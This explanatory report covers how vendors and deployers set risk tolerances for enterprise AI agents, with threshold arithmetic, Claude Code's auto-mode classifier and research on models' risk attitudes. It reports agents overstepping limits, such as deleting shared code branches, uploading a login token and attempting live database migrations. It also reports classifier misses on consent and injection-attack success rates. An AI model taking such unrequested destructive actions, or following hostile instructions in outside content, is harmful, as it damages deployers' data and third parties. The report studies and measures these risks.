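# Who Should Set Risk Tolerances for Enterprise AI Agents: Vendors or Deployers

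## What a risk tolerance is and who could set it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, with little supervision. Companies buy agents to do work that their employees used to do, and mistakes in some of that work can be expensive to fix. A risk tolerance is the limit on risk for one activity. For an agent, it is usually how likely harm must be before the agent stops or asks a person.

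Suppose an engineer at an online retailer asks an agent to clear out unused cloud resources. The agent finds a database that no application has queried for ninety days. Most likely it is left over from an old test, though it could be an archive that the finance department opens once a year. Deleting it would save a few dollars but could be very expensive if it is still needed. *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?*, from the AI software vendor DataRobot, notes that deleting a record is far harder to undo than writing a bad summary. Whether the agent deletes the database depends on how sure it has to be, which people decided before the engineer typed the request.

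Several parties may have contributed to it. The model developer trained the underlying model, which affects how readily the agent acts when in doubt. The vendor sells the agent as a product and adds rules, checks and defaults (settings that apply until the customer changes them). The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent and decides which systems it can reach. The employee who gives the task may add "ask me before you delete anything", or may approve every request without reading it. Third parties, meaning everyone else the agent's actions affect, had no say. They include shoppers whose order histories were in the database.

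These are roles, and one company can hold several. A model developer that sells its own agent is also a vendor, and if its own staff use that agent it is a deployer too. Nor has anyone finished working out what each role owes the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought more than 400 people together in May 2026 to discuss AI incidents. Six months later, the bulletin NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

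### Appetite, tolerance and attitude

Risk managers had a vocabulary for such limits long before AI agents existed. Much of it comes from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper written for COSO, describes risk appetite as the amount of risk, broadly speaking, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. One of its examples is a health services organisation with a low appetite for risks to patient safety and a higher one for delays in responding to every patient's needs. Staff can see from this that safety comes before speed, but it is too general for a nurse to use in managing a waiting room.

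Risk tolerance applies the appetite to a specific objective, preferably in the units the organisation already uses to measure it. The same health organisation accepts that, 5% of the time, patients with non-life-threatening conditions may wait up to four hours. In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to the case of an agent, a company requires enough backup for its computer systems to keep the likelihood of failure below 0.01%. The retailer's appetite might be "very little risk to customer records, more to test systems", and its tolerance "no deletion where the chance that somebody needs the data is above one in ten thousand".

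Risk attitude is a separate concept. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073 unchanged, defines it loosely as an organisation's approach to assessing risk and then pursuing, retaining, taking or turning away from it. The narrower sense that matters for agents is how a decision-maker weighs possible losses against possible gains when the odds are known. For example, two equally wealthy firms might each be offered a coin toss that wins $300,000 or loses $200,000, for an average gain of $50,000. If one accepts and the other declines, the reason is their different risk attitudes, not a mistake about the odds.

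The wealth has to be equal in that example because a poorer firm might decline for another reason, namely that it could not survive the loss. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) uses the term "risk capacity" for the most risk a firm can assume with the resources it has. The Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote it mainly with the largest banks in mind. It avoids the word "tolerance" because authors use it with slightly different meanings, and uses "risk limits" for the numbers that a bank hands down to its business lines. Even the COSO paper uses "tolerance" in two ways, sometimes for a hard ceiling and sometimes for a margin around a target, as with the lender that aims to keep loan losses under 0.25% of its portfolio and expects significant remedial action above 0.28%. The ceiling is the useful sense for an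 agent, since an action either runs or does not.

### The block threshold

The risk ceiling for an agent's action is its block threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the product stops the action or sends it to a person. Where to set this threshold can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Call the probability that the deletion is harmful *p*. If it is harmful and goes ahead, the loss is *L*. If it is harmless and the product blocks it anyway, the cost is *c*: the delay, the engineer's irritation, another month's storage bill. Going ahead then has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because a block costs something only when the action was harmless. Going ahead is the cheaper course when

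*pL* < (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* < *c* / (*c* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the block threshold. The threshold for sending the action to a person is *c*/*L* if the interruption costs *c* whether or not the action was harmful and the person always catches the harmful ones. The two thresholds are almost the same whenever *L* is much larger than *c*.

Suppose two deployers use the same product, and an unnecessary block costs each of them $5. Deployer A keeps only test data that it can rebuild for $500, while Deployer B keeps its only copy of records worth $500,000. The last two rows of the table show each deployer's expected loss on a deletion with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is between their two thresholds.

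| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless block (*c*) | $5 | $5 |
| Loss from a harmful deletion (*L*) | $500 | $500,000 |
| Block threshold | about 1% | about 0.001% |
| Expected cost of going ahead at *p* = 0.1% | $0.50 | $500 |
| Expected cost of blocking at *p* = 0.1% | about $5 | about $5 |

A should let this deletion run, but B should stop it, so no single threshold suits both, and a compromise is wrong for each of them over part of the range. A strict setting wastes about $4.50 of A's money each time, while a loose one costs B about $495. If a vendor has more than about 110 customers like A for every one like B, all with equal numbers of such deletions, the loose setting produces the smaller total loss. A well-meaning vendor could therefore choose it and leave B badly exposed.

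The formula also works backwards. A product that blocks at 1%, where a needless block costs $5, behaves as though a wrong deletion cost $495, though perhaps nobody at the vendor ever thought of that figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about model developers: a company that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it picks, and outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise. The paper examines the published safety policies of twelve developers and finds that none expressed its tolerance as probability times severity or documented how it arrived at one. Those policies deal with catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons, so they are not evidence of how anyone tunes a check on deletions, but they do suggest that model developers have little practice in writing such numbers down.

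The simple formula leaves out a firm's attitude to risk and the question of whose losses count in *L*. It treats a 1% chance of losing $500 as equivalent to a certain loss of $5, but a cautious firm may not. If B weighs its large loss at double its dollar value, its threshold halves to about 0.0005%. A deployer that considers only its own losses, however carefully, will also set its tolerance too loosely for the outsiders its agent could harm. Suppose A's wrong deletion would also cost outsiders $4,500. A should block at about 1% if it counts only its own $500 loss, but at about 0.1% if it counts everyone's losses.

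### Whose tolerance the standards have in mind

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter on risk, *Framing Risk* (2023), states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as the readiness of an organisation or "AI actor" to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST says that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the use. It says organisations should follow any rules their sector or profession already has, and where there are none they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST is revising the framework, but this text is still current. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the changes the White House requested in July 2025 include deleting references to misinformation, to diversity, equity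 and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions do not affect the passage on tolerance.

An organisation should set its own risk tolerance, but one organisation may sell an agent and another run it. NIST expects every party to manage the risk in what it develops, deploys or uses, so vendor and deployer each have a tolerance. Its framework has no rule for when the two conflict within one product. According to NIST, they might conflict because a developer and a deployer can see the same system's risks differently and measure them by different methods, and the developer may not disclose its methods. Developers also often do not know how customers will use the system.

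Neither the vendor nor the deployer can work out the right threshold alone, because each knows different parts of the formula. The vendor is better placed to estimate *p*, because it built the check and can test how often the check misjudges an action. The deployer is better placed to know *c* and *L*, because the database and the engineer's time belong to it.

The older risk standards mostly assumed that whoever sets the limit also bears the risk. Under COSO, management sets tolerances within an appetite that the board has reviewed, and Rittenberg and Martens insist that no appetite is "right" for everyone. The Financial Stability Board likewise has a bank's board approve its appetite statement. It adds that the bank's framework should cover activities outside its direct control, including those of outsourcing suppliers, and that a bank should not base its limits strictly on comparison with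 its peers. A default that a vendor ships unchanged to all its customers fits badly with that advice. The ISO vocabulary defines a "risk owner" as the person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. With an agent product, different parties can hold the accountability and the authority. The retailer has to account for the lost database, but only the vendor can change the setting that allowed the deletion.

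American bank supervisors have so far kept to the older assumption. In its framework for examiners, the OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. It expects them to handle AI risks within their existing risk management. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced the technology is, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This in effect treats *L* as the most important part of the sum, and it is also the part the deployer knows best.

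Deployers can badly misjudge their own losses, so they should not necessarily set every risk tolerance. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance, without realizing that the government could also shut it down. In another company they describe, a division did not understand that a company policy was meant to limit a significant risk, so it failed to follow the policy and lost money. A deployer that loosens a vendor's default without knowing why the vendor chose it can make the same mistake.

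The larger party also has an advantage in testing. To be 95% confident that a class of deletions goes wrong less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 in a row without harm. For a limit of 0.001%, the tester needs about 300,000. A vendor with many customers might collect that many comparable cases, but a single retailer probably never will, so it depends on whatever the vendor publishes about the check's error rates.

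Asking who should set an agent's risk tolerance therefore means asking who chooses the number, who can see it, and who bears the loss when it is wrong. These may be different parties. In the retailer's case, the vendor may have chosen the threshold, and perhaps nobody at the retailer knows it, but the retailer and its customers bear the loss, subject to the contract and the courts.

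## Which risk settings the vendor fixes and which the deployer can change

How much risk an agent takes depends on several layers of the product, and no single company controls all of them. The table lists these layers, from model training to the access the deployer grants. Its entries describe Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic is both the vendor of Claude Code and the developer of the Claude models it uses.

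| Layer | Who controls it | What the deployer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The model developer; the deployer can only choose among models | Public test reports and the agent's behaviour |
| Usage rules | The vendor | The published terms, and a notice when a safeguard flags a message |
| Automated checks on actions | The vendor writes the method; the deployer can edit some of the rules | The rules and the blocks, but not which of the allowed actions were harmful |
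| Defaults | The vendor, until the deployer changes them | The documentation and the settings |
| Administrator settings | The deployer, from the options the vendor offers | Everything |
| Permissions | The deployer | Everything |

### The trained model and the usage rules

The trained model determines which actions the agent attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering article, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Its models had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended.

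A deployer cannot train that habit away, but it can choose which models its staff use. According to Anthropic's changelog, administrators gained a setting on 25 September 2026 that allows only the exact model versions they list, so a new release stays blocked until they add it. Without that setting, the trained layer can change when the vendor replaces a default model. On 28 September, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model on Anthropic's own service.

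The vendor can also change how the agent behaves by giving the model instructions. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes. A deployer that turns on auto mode only to reduce approval prompts therefore also gets an agent that asks fewer questions.

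The vendor's usage rules limit what customers may do with the product, and deployers cannot change them. Safeguards in the product help enforce the rules by flagging some messages, for example on cybersecurity, and the session may then continue on a different model. Customers can turn off this automatic switch, but since late September Anthropic's service has chosen the replacement model itself, even for customers who had pinned one of its Opus models. Usage rules address misuse, and a company is free to delete its own data, so they would not stop the retailer's agent from deleting an old database.

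### How the automated check decides

In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves most commands and file edits. Auto mode hands those approvals to a second AI model, the classifier. The classifier usually doesn't review file reads, file edits inside the project, or commands that match a narrow permission the customer has already given. It reviews most other actions before they run, including commands to the operating system, web requests and calls to outside tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of them.

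Anthropic wrote the classifier's instructions as a template that is the same for every customer, except for three slots that hold the customer's policy. The fixed text covers how to work out what a command would really do, how to tell whether the user agreed to it, and in what order to apply the rules. Under its rules on consent, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches. The slots hold the customer's environment (the repositories, storage and internet domains that count as the company's own), the kinds of action to block, and exceptions to those blocks. All three come with defaults, which in March counted only the repository in use as the company's own and blocked more than twenty kinds of action, with a short list of exceptions.

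Customers write their entries as ordinary sentences. Anthropic's configuration guide now divides the block rules into two lists, soft and hard. A specific request from the user can override a soft block, but no request can override a hard block while auto mode is on.

In the retailer's case, a current default rule blocks the agent from deleting a data store that it did not create and that the user did not name. The engineer's request to "clear out unused cloud resources" names no database, so the check should stop the deletion. If the engineer had asked the agent to delete that particular database, the request could have lifted the block. If the retailer's administrator had put database deletions on the hard list, the engineer would have had to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

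The slots therefore let a deployer describe what is valuable to it, which roughly supplies the loss side of the threshold calculation, but none of them takes a probability. The classifier outputs yes or no, and the probability at which its answer changes depends on the wording of its instructions and on the underlying model. The vendor controls most of that wording and, by default, the model.

A deployer can see much of this. One command prints every built-in rule in full, and another prints the rules in force after the customer's changes, but neither prints the template. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually gets the name of the rule. Since mid-October, administrators who collect Claude Code's event data can also distinguish the classifier's decisions from those made by their company's own permission rules. They cannot count the classifier's misses from these records, because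 a harmful action it allowed looks the same as a harmless one until somebody discovers the damage.

### A stricter setting and a looser one

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second uses step-by-step reasoning to recheck the actions the first flagged, and allows those it finds harmless. Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it allows.

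| | First stage alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negative rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negative rate, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks to about a twentieth, but it also lets through about two and a half times the share of real harmful actions. Anthropic ships the full check. Whether that is the better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

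Suppose one action in every 1,000 is dangerous. The first stage alone would then wrongly block about 85 of the 999 harmless actions, against about 4 for the full check. It would miss 0.066 dangerous actions on average, against 0.17. Going from the first stage to the full check thus saves about 81 wrongful blocks and adds 0.104 misses. If a wrongful block costs *c* and a miss costs *L*, the full check is cheaper only when

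0.104 × *L* < 80.9 × *c*, which means *L* < 778 × *c*.

The full check is the better choice only if a miss costs less than about 780 times as much as a wrongful block. By choosing it for everyone, Anthropic has in effect treated every deployer as below that ratio. In the earlier threshold example, where a needless block cost each deployer $5, this is true of Deployer A, which could rebuild its test data for $500 (100 times the cost of a block), but not of Deployer B, whose records were worth $500,000 (100,000 times the cost).

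| Expected cost per 1,000 actions | First stage alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | about $458 | about $105 |
| Deployer B | about $33,400 | about $85,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the share of actions that are dangerous, and the March article includes no estimate of that share. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the break-even ratio falls to about 77, and if one in 10,000 is, it rises to about 7,800. A deployer that keeps its agent on well-understood tasks, where dangerous actions are rarer, can therefore accept the looser setting at much higher stakes.

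In auto mode, the agent gets a reason with each refusal and usually finds another way, so a wrongful block may require only one retry and no human time. If a retry costs ten cents, the break-even loss is only $78, and even Deployer A would do better with the stricter setting. But Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the stricter setting's false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach twenty wrongful blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. The stricter setting would therefore bring people back into long sessions, which auto mode is meant to avoid.

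The 17% miss rate is the least certain figure because it comes from 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two settings differ by five or six cases, and if the true gap were half as large, the break-even ratio would double to about 1,560. The false positive rates come from far more data, but all of it is from Anthropic employees. Another company may see more wrongful blocks until it configures the classifier to recognize its own systems.

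Anthropic was fairly candid about what the 17% means. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a regression for those who had been carefully approving every action. It also advised against relying on auto mode in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. A deployer like B thus had the vendor's advice not to use the product this way, but did not have a stricter version of it.

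### What a customer can adjust

Neither the configuration guide nor the documentation on permission modes lists a setting that would let a customer stop at the first stage. Anthropic says the counts of three and twenty blocks are "not configurable". Customers can add categories to the block lists, require a person's approval for particular commands, or send every operating-system command through the classifier, including those that an existing permission would otherwise allow. These options make the product more cautious by changing which actions it examines or forbids, but they do not change how much doubt is enough to stop an action.

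Since 16 October, customers have also been able to choose the model that runs the classifier on their side. The choice has no effect when Anthropic's servers do the checking, as they now do for many sessions. The March error rates are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. A customer that picks a different model gets a different mix of errors and would have to measure it itself.

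The fixed template also matters because it contains the rules on consent, which customers cannot edit. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to an action that went further. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the rules but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That judgement may well be right for its customers on average, but Deployer B would probably have accepted the extra blocks.

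A hard block avoids the problem for one category at a time, because it applies regardless of consent. Deployers have found other adjustments too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes three companies that use the feature every day. A platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told the classifier not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Teams there that work on core intellectual property learned to make the classifier more or less permissive by editing the text in its slots. A customer can therefore shift the balance of errors by experimenting, but it has no published error rates for the resulting version.

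### How the default changed

When Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026, companies had to opt in. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026), described the existing default, which asked for approval of every file edit and command, as purposefully conservative. An administrator had to approve auto mode before staff could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In July Anthropic made auto mode generally available. It also dropped a separate opt-in for customers who use Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its release notes for that month.

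On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual plans and on the Team plan for organisations would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on the day. Anyone who had pinned a different default kept it, as did companies whose administrators had set one. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the cloud platforms stayed on manual approval so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them in the coming month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

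On 28 September, Anthropic switched terminal sessions, and those in the code editor VS Code, to start in auto mode on every plan and provider unless the customer has configured something else, according to one line in that day's changelog. The line does not mention a notice to administrators. Ganglani (2026) complains in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a developer's blog post from November, that Anthropic made the change "quietly". That is a reasonable description of how the change reached the largest customers, but not a fair one of the August announcement, which was long and detailed. Users also see a notice the first time a session starts in the new mode.

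On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, in which no person is present to approve actions. Most of these were on other companies' cloud platforms. On 16 October it returned the default to manual mode, in which an action that needs approval fails unless the deployer has approved it in advance. A deployer that never changed the setting could therefore have had one risk tolerance in mid-September, another in early October and the first one again by the end of October.

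In a note added to its August article on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. An administrator who read only that note could have concluded that nothing had changed yet, but Claude Code had by then been starting in auto mode on Enterprise plans for more than three weeks. The exception was organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, where sessions still start in manual mode.

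In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, new Enterprise tasks still start with manual approval by default, except in Chrome's side panel, where automatic approval is already the default, according to Anthropic's guide for organisations. Anthropic's *Release notes* list new security and administrator controls for Enterprise plans on 5 November, but no change to that default through 12 November. On 6 November, Anthropic made Claude Code stricter for customers who have turned off usage data collection. If Anthropic's server cannot check an action, Claude Code now refuses it or asks a person instead of falling back on the customer's own classifier.

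### The evidence for the new default

In March Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to people who were running the agent without any checks. The August default instead switched people who had left manual approval on, because those running without checks had already chosen another mode. To justify the change, Anthropic had to show that the classifier does at least as well as people answering approval prompts.

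Its first piece of evidence was that users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in the March article). We can't judge from that rate how carefully users review prompts without knowing what share deserved approval. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A more suggestive comparison is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work.

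The 1,053-tester study is better evidence. Anthropic hired professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

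The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both, so testers caught about one in twenty of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A deployer that kept routine approval prompts on top of the classifier would have raised the catch rate in this study from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it gains commercially if customers let the agent work for longer without interruption. The design also favoured the classifier in some respects. The testers worked in a test environment with no data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a command than an engineer at the retailer would have when looking at one that deletes the retailer's records. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the misses in March mostly depended on whether the user had agreed to something,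 which is harder to judge. The published results compare only the dangerous commands that each side caught and give no figures for harmless ones that either blocked. The testers also had to answer every prompt, so the study cannot show how well people would do if they saw only the few actions that a check had flagged.

Even so, the gap is wide enough that these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for ordinary use. Real engineers four times as attentive as the testers would still catch only a little over half. The study supports the claim that auto mode beats habitual clicking, but it does not show that 89% is enough for Deployer B.

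Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each for how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that nobody had explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference runs in the same direction as in the study, but this evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

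The same article compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent. Codex also lets customers choose how much checking they want, through its Auto-review and Full Access modes. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios in which outside content carried hostile instructions, ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access, so a customer's choice of Full Access over Auto-review more than tripled the success rate. No attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with Claude Code's checks off.

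For this kind of risk, the choice of trained model made a larger difference than the choice of mode. But a competitor paid for the test, and both products were tested through the testing company's browser connection, which lacked safeguards that each vendor builds into its own browser connection. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

### Administrator settings and permissions

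Administrators can override most of the defaults. In Claude Code, they can set the mode in which sessions start, turn off auto mode for the whole organisation, or forbid the mode that skips nearly all checks. Forbidding that mode may matter most, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in it in June 2026. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

An organisation's risk tolerance can still differ from an employee's, and Anthropic's two products handle this in opposite ways. In Claude Code, the company's rules for the classifier and the developer's own rules add together. A developer cannot delete a company rule but can add an exception that overrides one of the company's soft blocks. Anthropic's guide warns that the combined rules are not a hard policy boundary and points administrators to a separate deny list, which applies before the classifier runs. In Cowork,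 an organisation setting and an employee's role both govern standing approval for tools that can change data, and the more restrictive of the two applies. Standing approval is off by default, so employees must approve these tools for each task. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that event records show whether a person or the software approved each action, so administrators can check afterwards how staff used the product.

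The deployer has the most control over permissions, meaning the accounts, files and networks that the agent can reach. Permissions apply regardless of what action the model attempts or how the classifier labels it. Vorwerck describes a gateway at Gusto, a business software company, that sits between the agents and outside tools and limits what each agent may do before auto mode applies. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit the most dangerous commands. One of Gusto's cloud engineers turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

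Permissions alone can express only two risk tolerances. Withholding a permission amounts to a block threshold of zero, since the action is blocked however unlikely the harm, and granting it with no further check amounts to a threshold of 100%. The retailer could give its agent an account that cannot delete databases. The agent then couldn't delete the finance archive, but the engineer would have to go through the unused databases by hand.

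## Whether the attitude to risk trained into a model can be measured and changed

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and automated checks stop some of what it tries. What it tries depends on the trained model, which may favour safe or risky options before anyone configures it. If models differ in this respect, a retailer that chooses a model is also choosing an attitude to risk, probably without knowing it.

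A single bet is enough to define the possible attitudes to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer an agent either a guaranteed $40 or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average, takes it. A risk-averse agent may take the $40, giving up $10 of average gain for certainty. A risk-seeking agent would still take the flip if the guaranteed amount were somewhat more than $50. The strength of an agent's attitude can be measured by the guaranteed sum it finds exactly as good as the flip. For the risk-averse agents that Dhoot and colleagues wanted to train, that sum is about $38.

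### How consistent models are

An agent that deletes a database it should have kept may have underestimated the danger, or it may have judged the danger correctly and gone ahead anyway. Only the second reflects its attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two by recording both how risky a participant rated a situation, from 0 to 100, and what the participant did. They tested 100 people and six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In three separate tasks, participants steered a simulated drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently emergency patients needed care, and divided money among investments of low, medium and high volatility.

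Each model did each task 100 times under varying conditions. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing how the decisions changed with perceived risk. They called a model more cautious if it made safer decisions at the same levels of perceived risk.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Leaving out an exception after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the orders were random, at least five of the six models would rank in the same order on all three tasks less than once in 2,000 tries.

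Although the models' order from most to least cautious was stable, each model's cut-offs moved from task to task. A deployer can therefore tell from the results which of two models is more cautious, but not how likely harm must be before either one stops. Some models were also inconsistent within a task. At similar levels of perceived risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same triage decision every time, while Grok 4 made its most common decision only 66% of the time.

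The models also fell within a narrow band of the human range. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on feedback from many people averages out the extremes. If so, an unusually cautious company could not get the attitude it wants just by choosing a different model. But six models are too few to establish that models vary less than people. If people's attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would span only about half the range of a hundred.

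### How wording changes the result

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put a number on the attitudes of twelve models. Five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and seven were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the returns vary), and the model answered with one letter. From hundreds of these choices, Buchanan and Foster estimated the value of β that best fitted the formula

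value = *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in per cent. A β of zero means risk neutrality, and a higher β means more risk aversion.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of β from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By the formula, they are equally good when β is about 0.0066. Qwen would choose the riskier one and Ministral the safer one, so a company deciding which of the two models should invest its cash would also be deciding how much risk to take.

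Buchanan and Foster then gave the open-weight models two other versions of the same choices. One had a compact layout with little surrounding text, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose".

| Estimated β | Main wording | Compact layout | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
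| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

In the compact layout, Ministral would switch to the riskier portfolio. Llama 3.1 (8B) went from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to the least, with a risk-aversion estimate of almost zero. The change of layout moved its estimate by slightly more than the gap between the most and least risk-averse models in the main wording.

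The two models that moved most also had the weakest preferences. By the paper's estimates for the main wording, Llama 3.1 (8B) would pick the safer of my two example portfolios only about 52% of the time, so a small change could easily reverse its preference. Gemma 4 would pick the riskier one about 95% of the time, and its estimate hardly moved. The worst instability may therefore be confined to small, nearly indifferent models. Buchanan and Foster did not run the wording test on the proprietary models.

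The order of the options mattered too. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open-weight models always chose it. When they had to trade return against risk, they chose by position rather than content in 14% of pairs, rising to 42% when the two options scored equally under the formula. The main estimates also come from immediate one-letter answers, whereas agents usually reason before they act. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason first, two became less risk-averse and two more.

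These findings are compatible with a stable order among models, because Sun and colleagues compared models on identical questions, while Buchanan and Foster changed the questions. A model seems to tend to take more or less risk than other models, but how much it takes in a particular job also depends on its instructions and on how it receives the information. The vendor of an agent product writes many of those instructions, so it could change the agent's attitude to risk by rewording them, perhaps unintentionally, without changing the model.

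A deployer should therefore test the agent on its own tasks, inside the product it will use, rather than rely on a published estimate for the model. The deployer can do this without the vendor's help. Buchanan and Foster tested the proprietary models using only their answers. They asked each of 400 questions 20 times in both orders, which produced 16,000 one-letter replies per model.

### Changing a model's attitude

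The simplest way to change a model's attitude to risk is through instructions in the prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open-weight models a 13-question test used by financial planners, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. With ordinary prompts, all six scored between 22 and 28, which counts as average on the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 when prompted to take risks and 15.9 when prompted to be cautious. A version of the same model specialised in mathematics fell only from 27.8 to 25.0 when prompted to be cautious. The instructions moved every model in the intended direction, but by amounts a deployer could not have predicted.

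Wang and colleagues then tried to give models a precise attitude to risk. They wrote target formulas for choosing between lotteries and measured how often each model's choices matched them. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not improve the match, but further training did. The better of two training methods, which teaches a model to prefer the right answer over the wrong one, produced matches of 85% to 98%, compared with 50% for guessing. Buchanan and Foster also came close to their targets when they trained Llama 3.1 (8B), getting β values of 0.00009 and 0.0046 when they aimed for 0.0001 and 0.0045. Each training run took under three hours.

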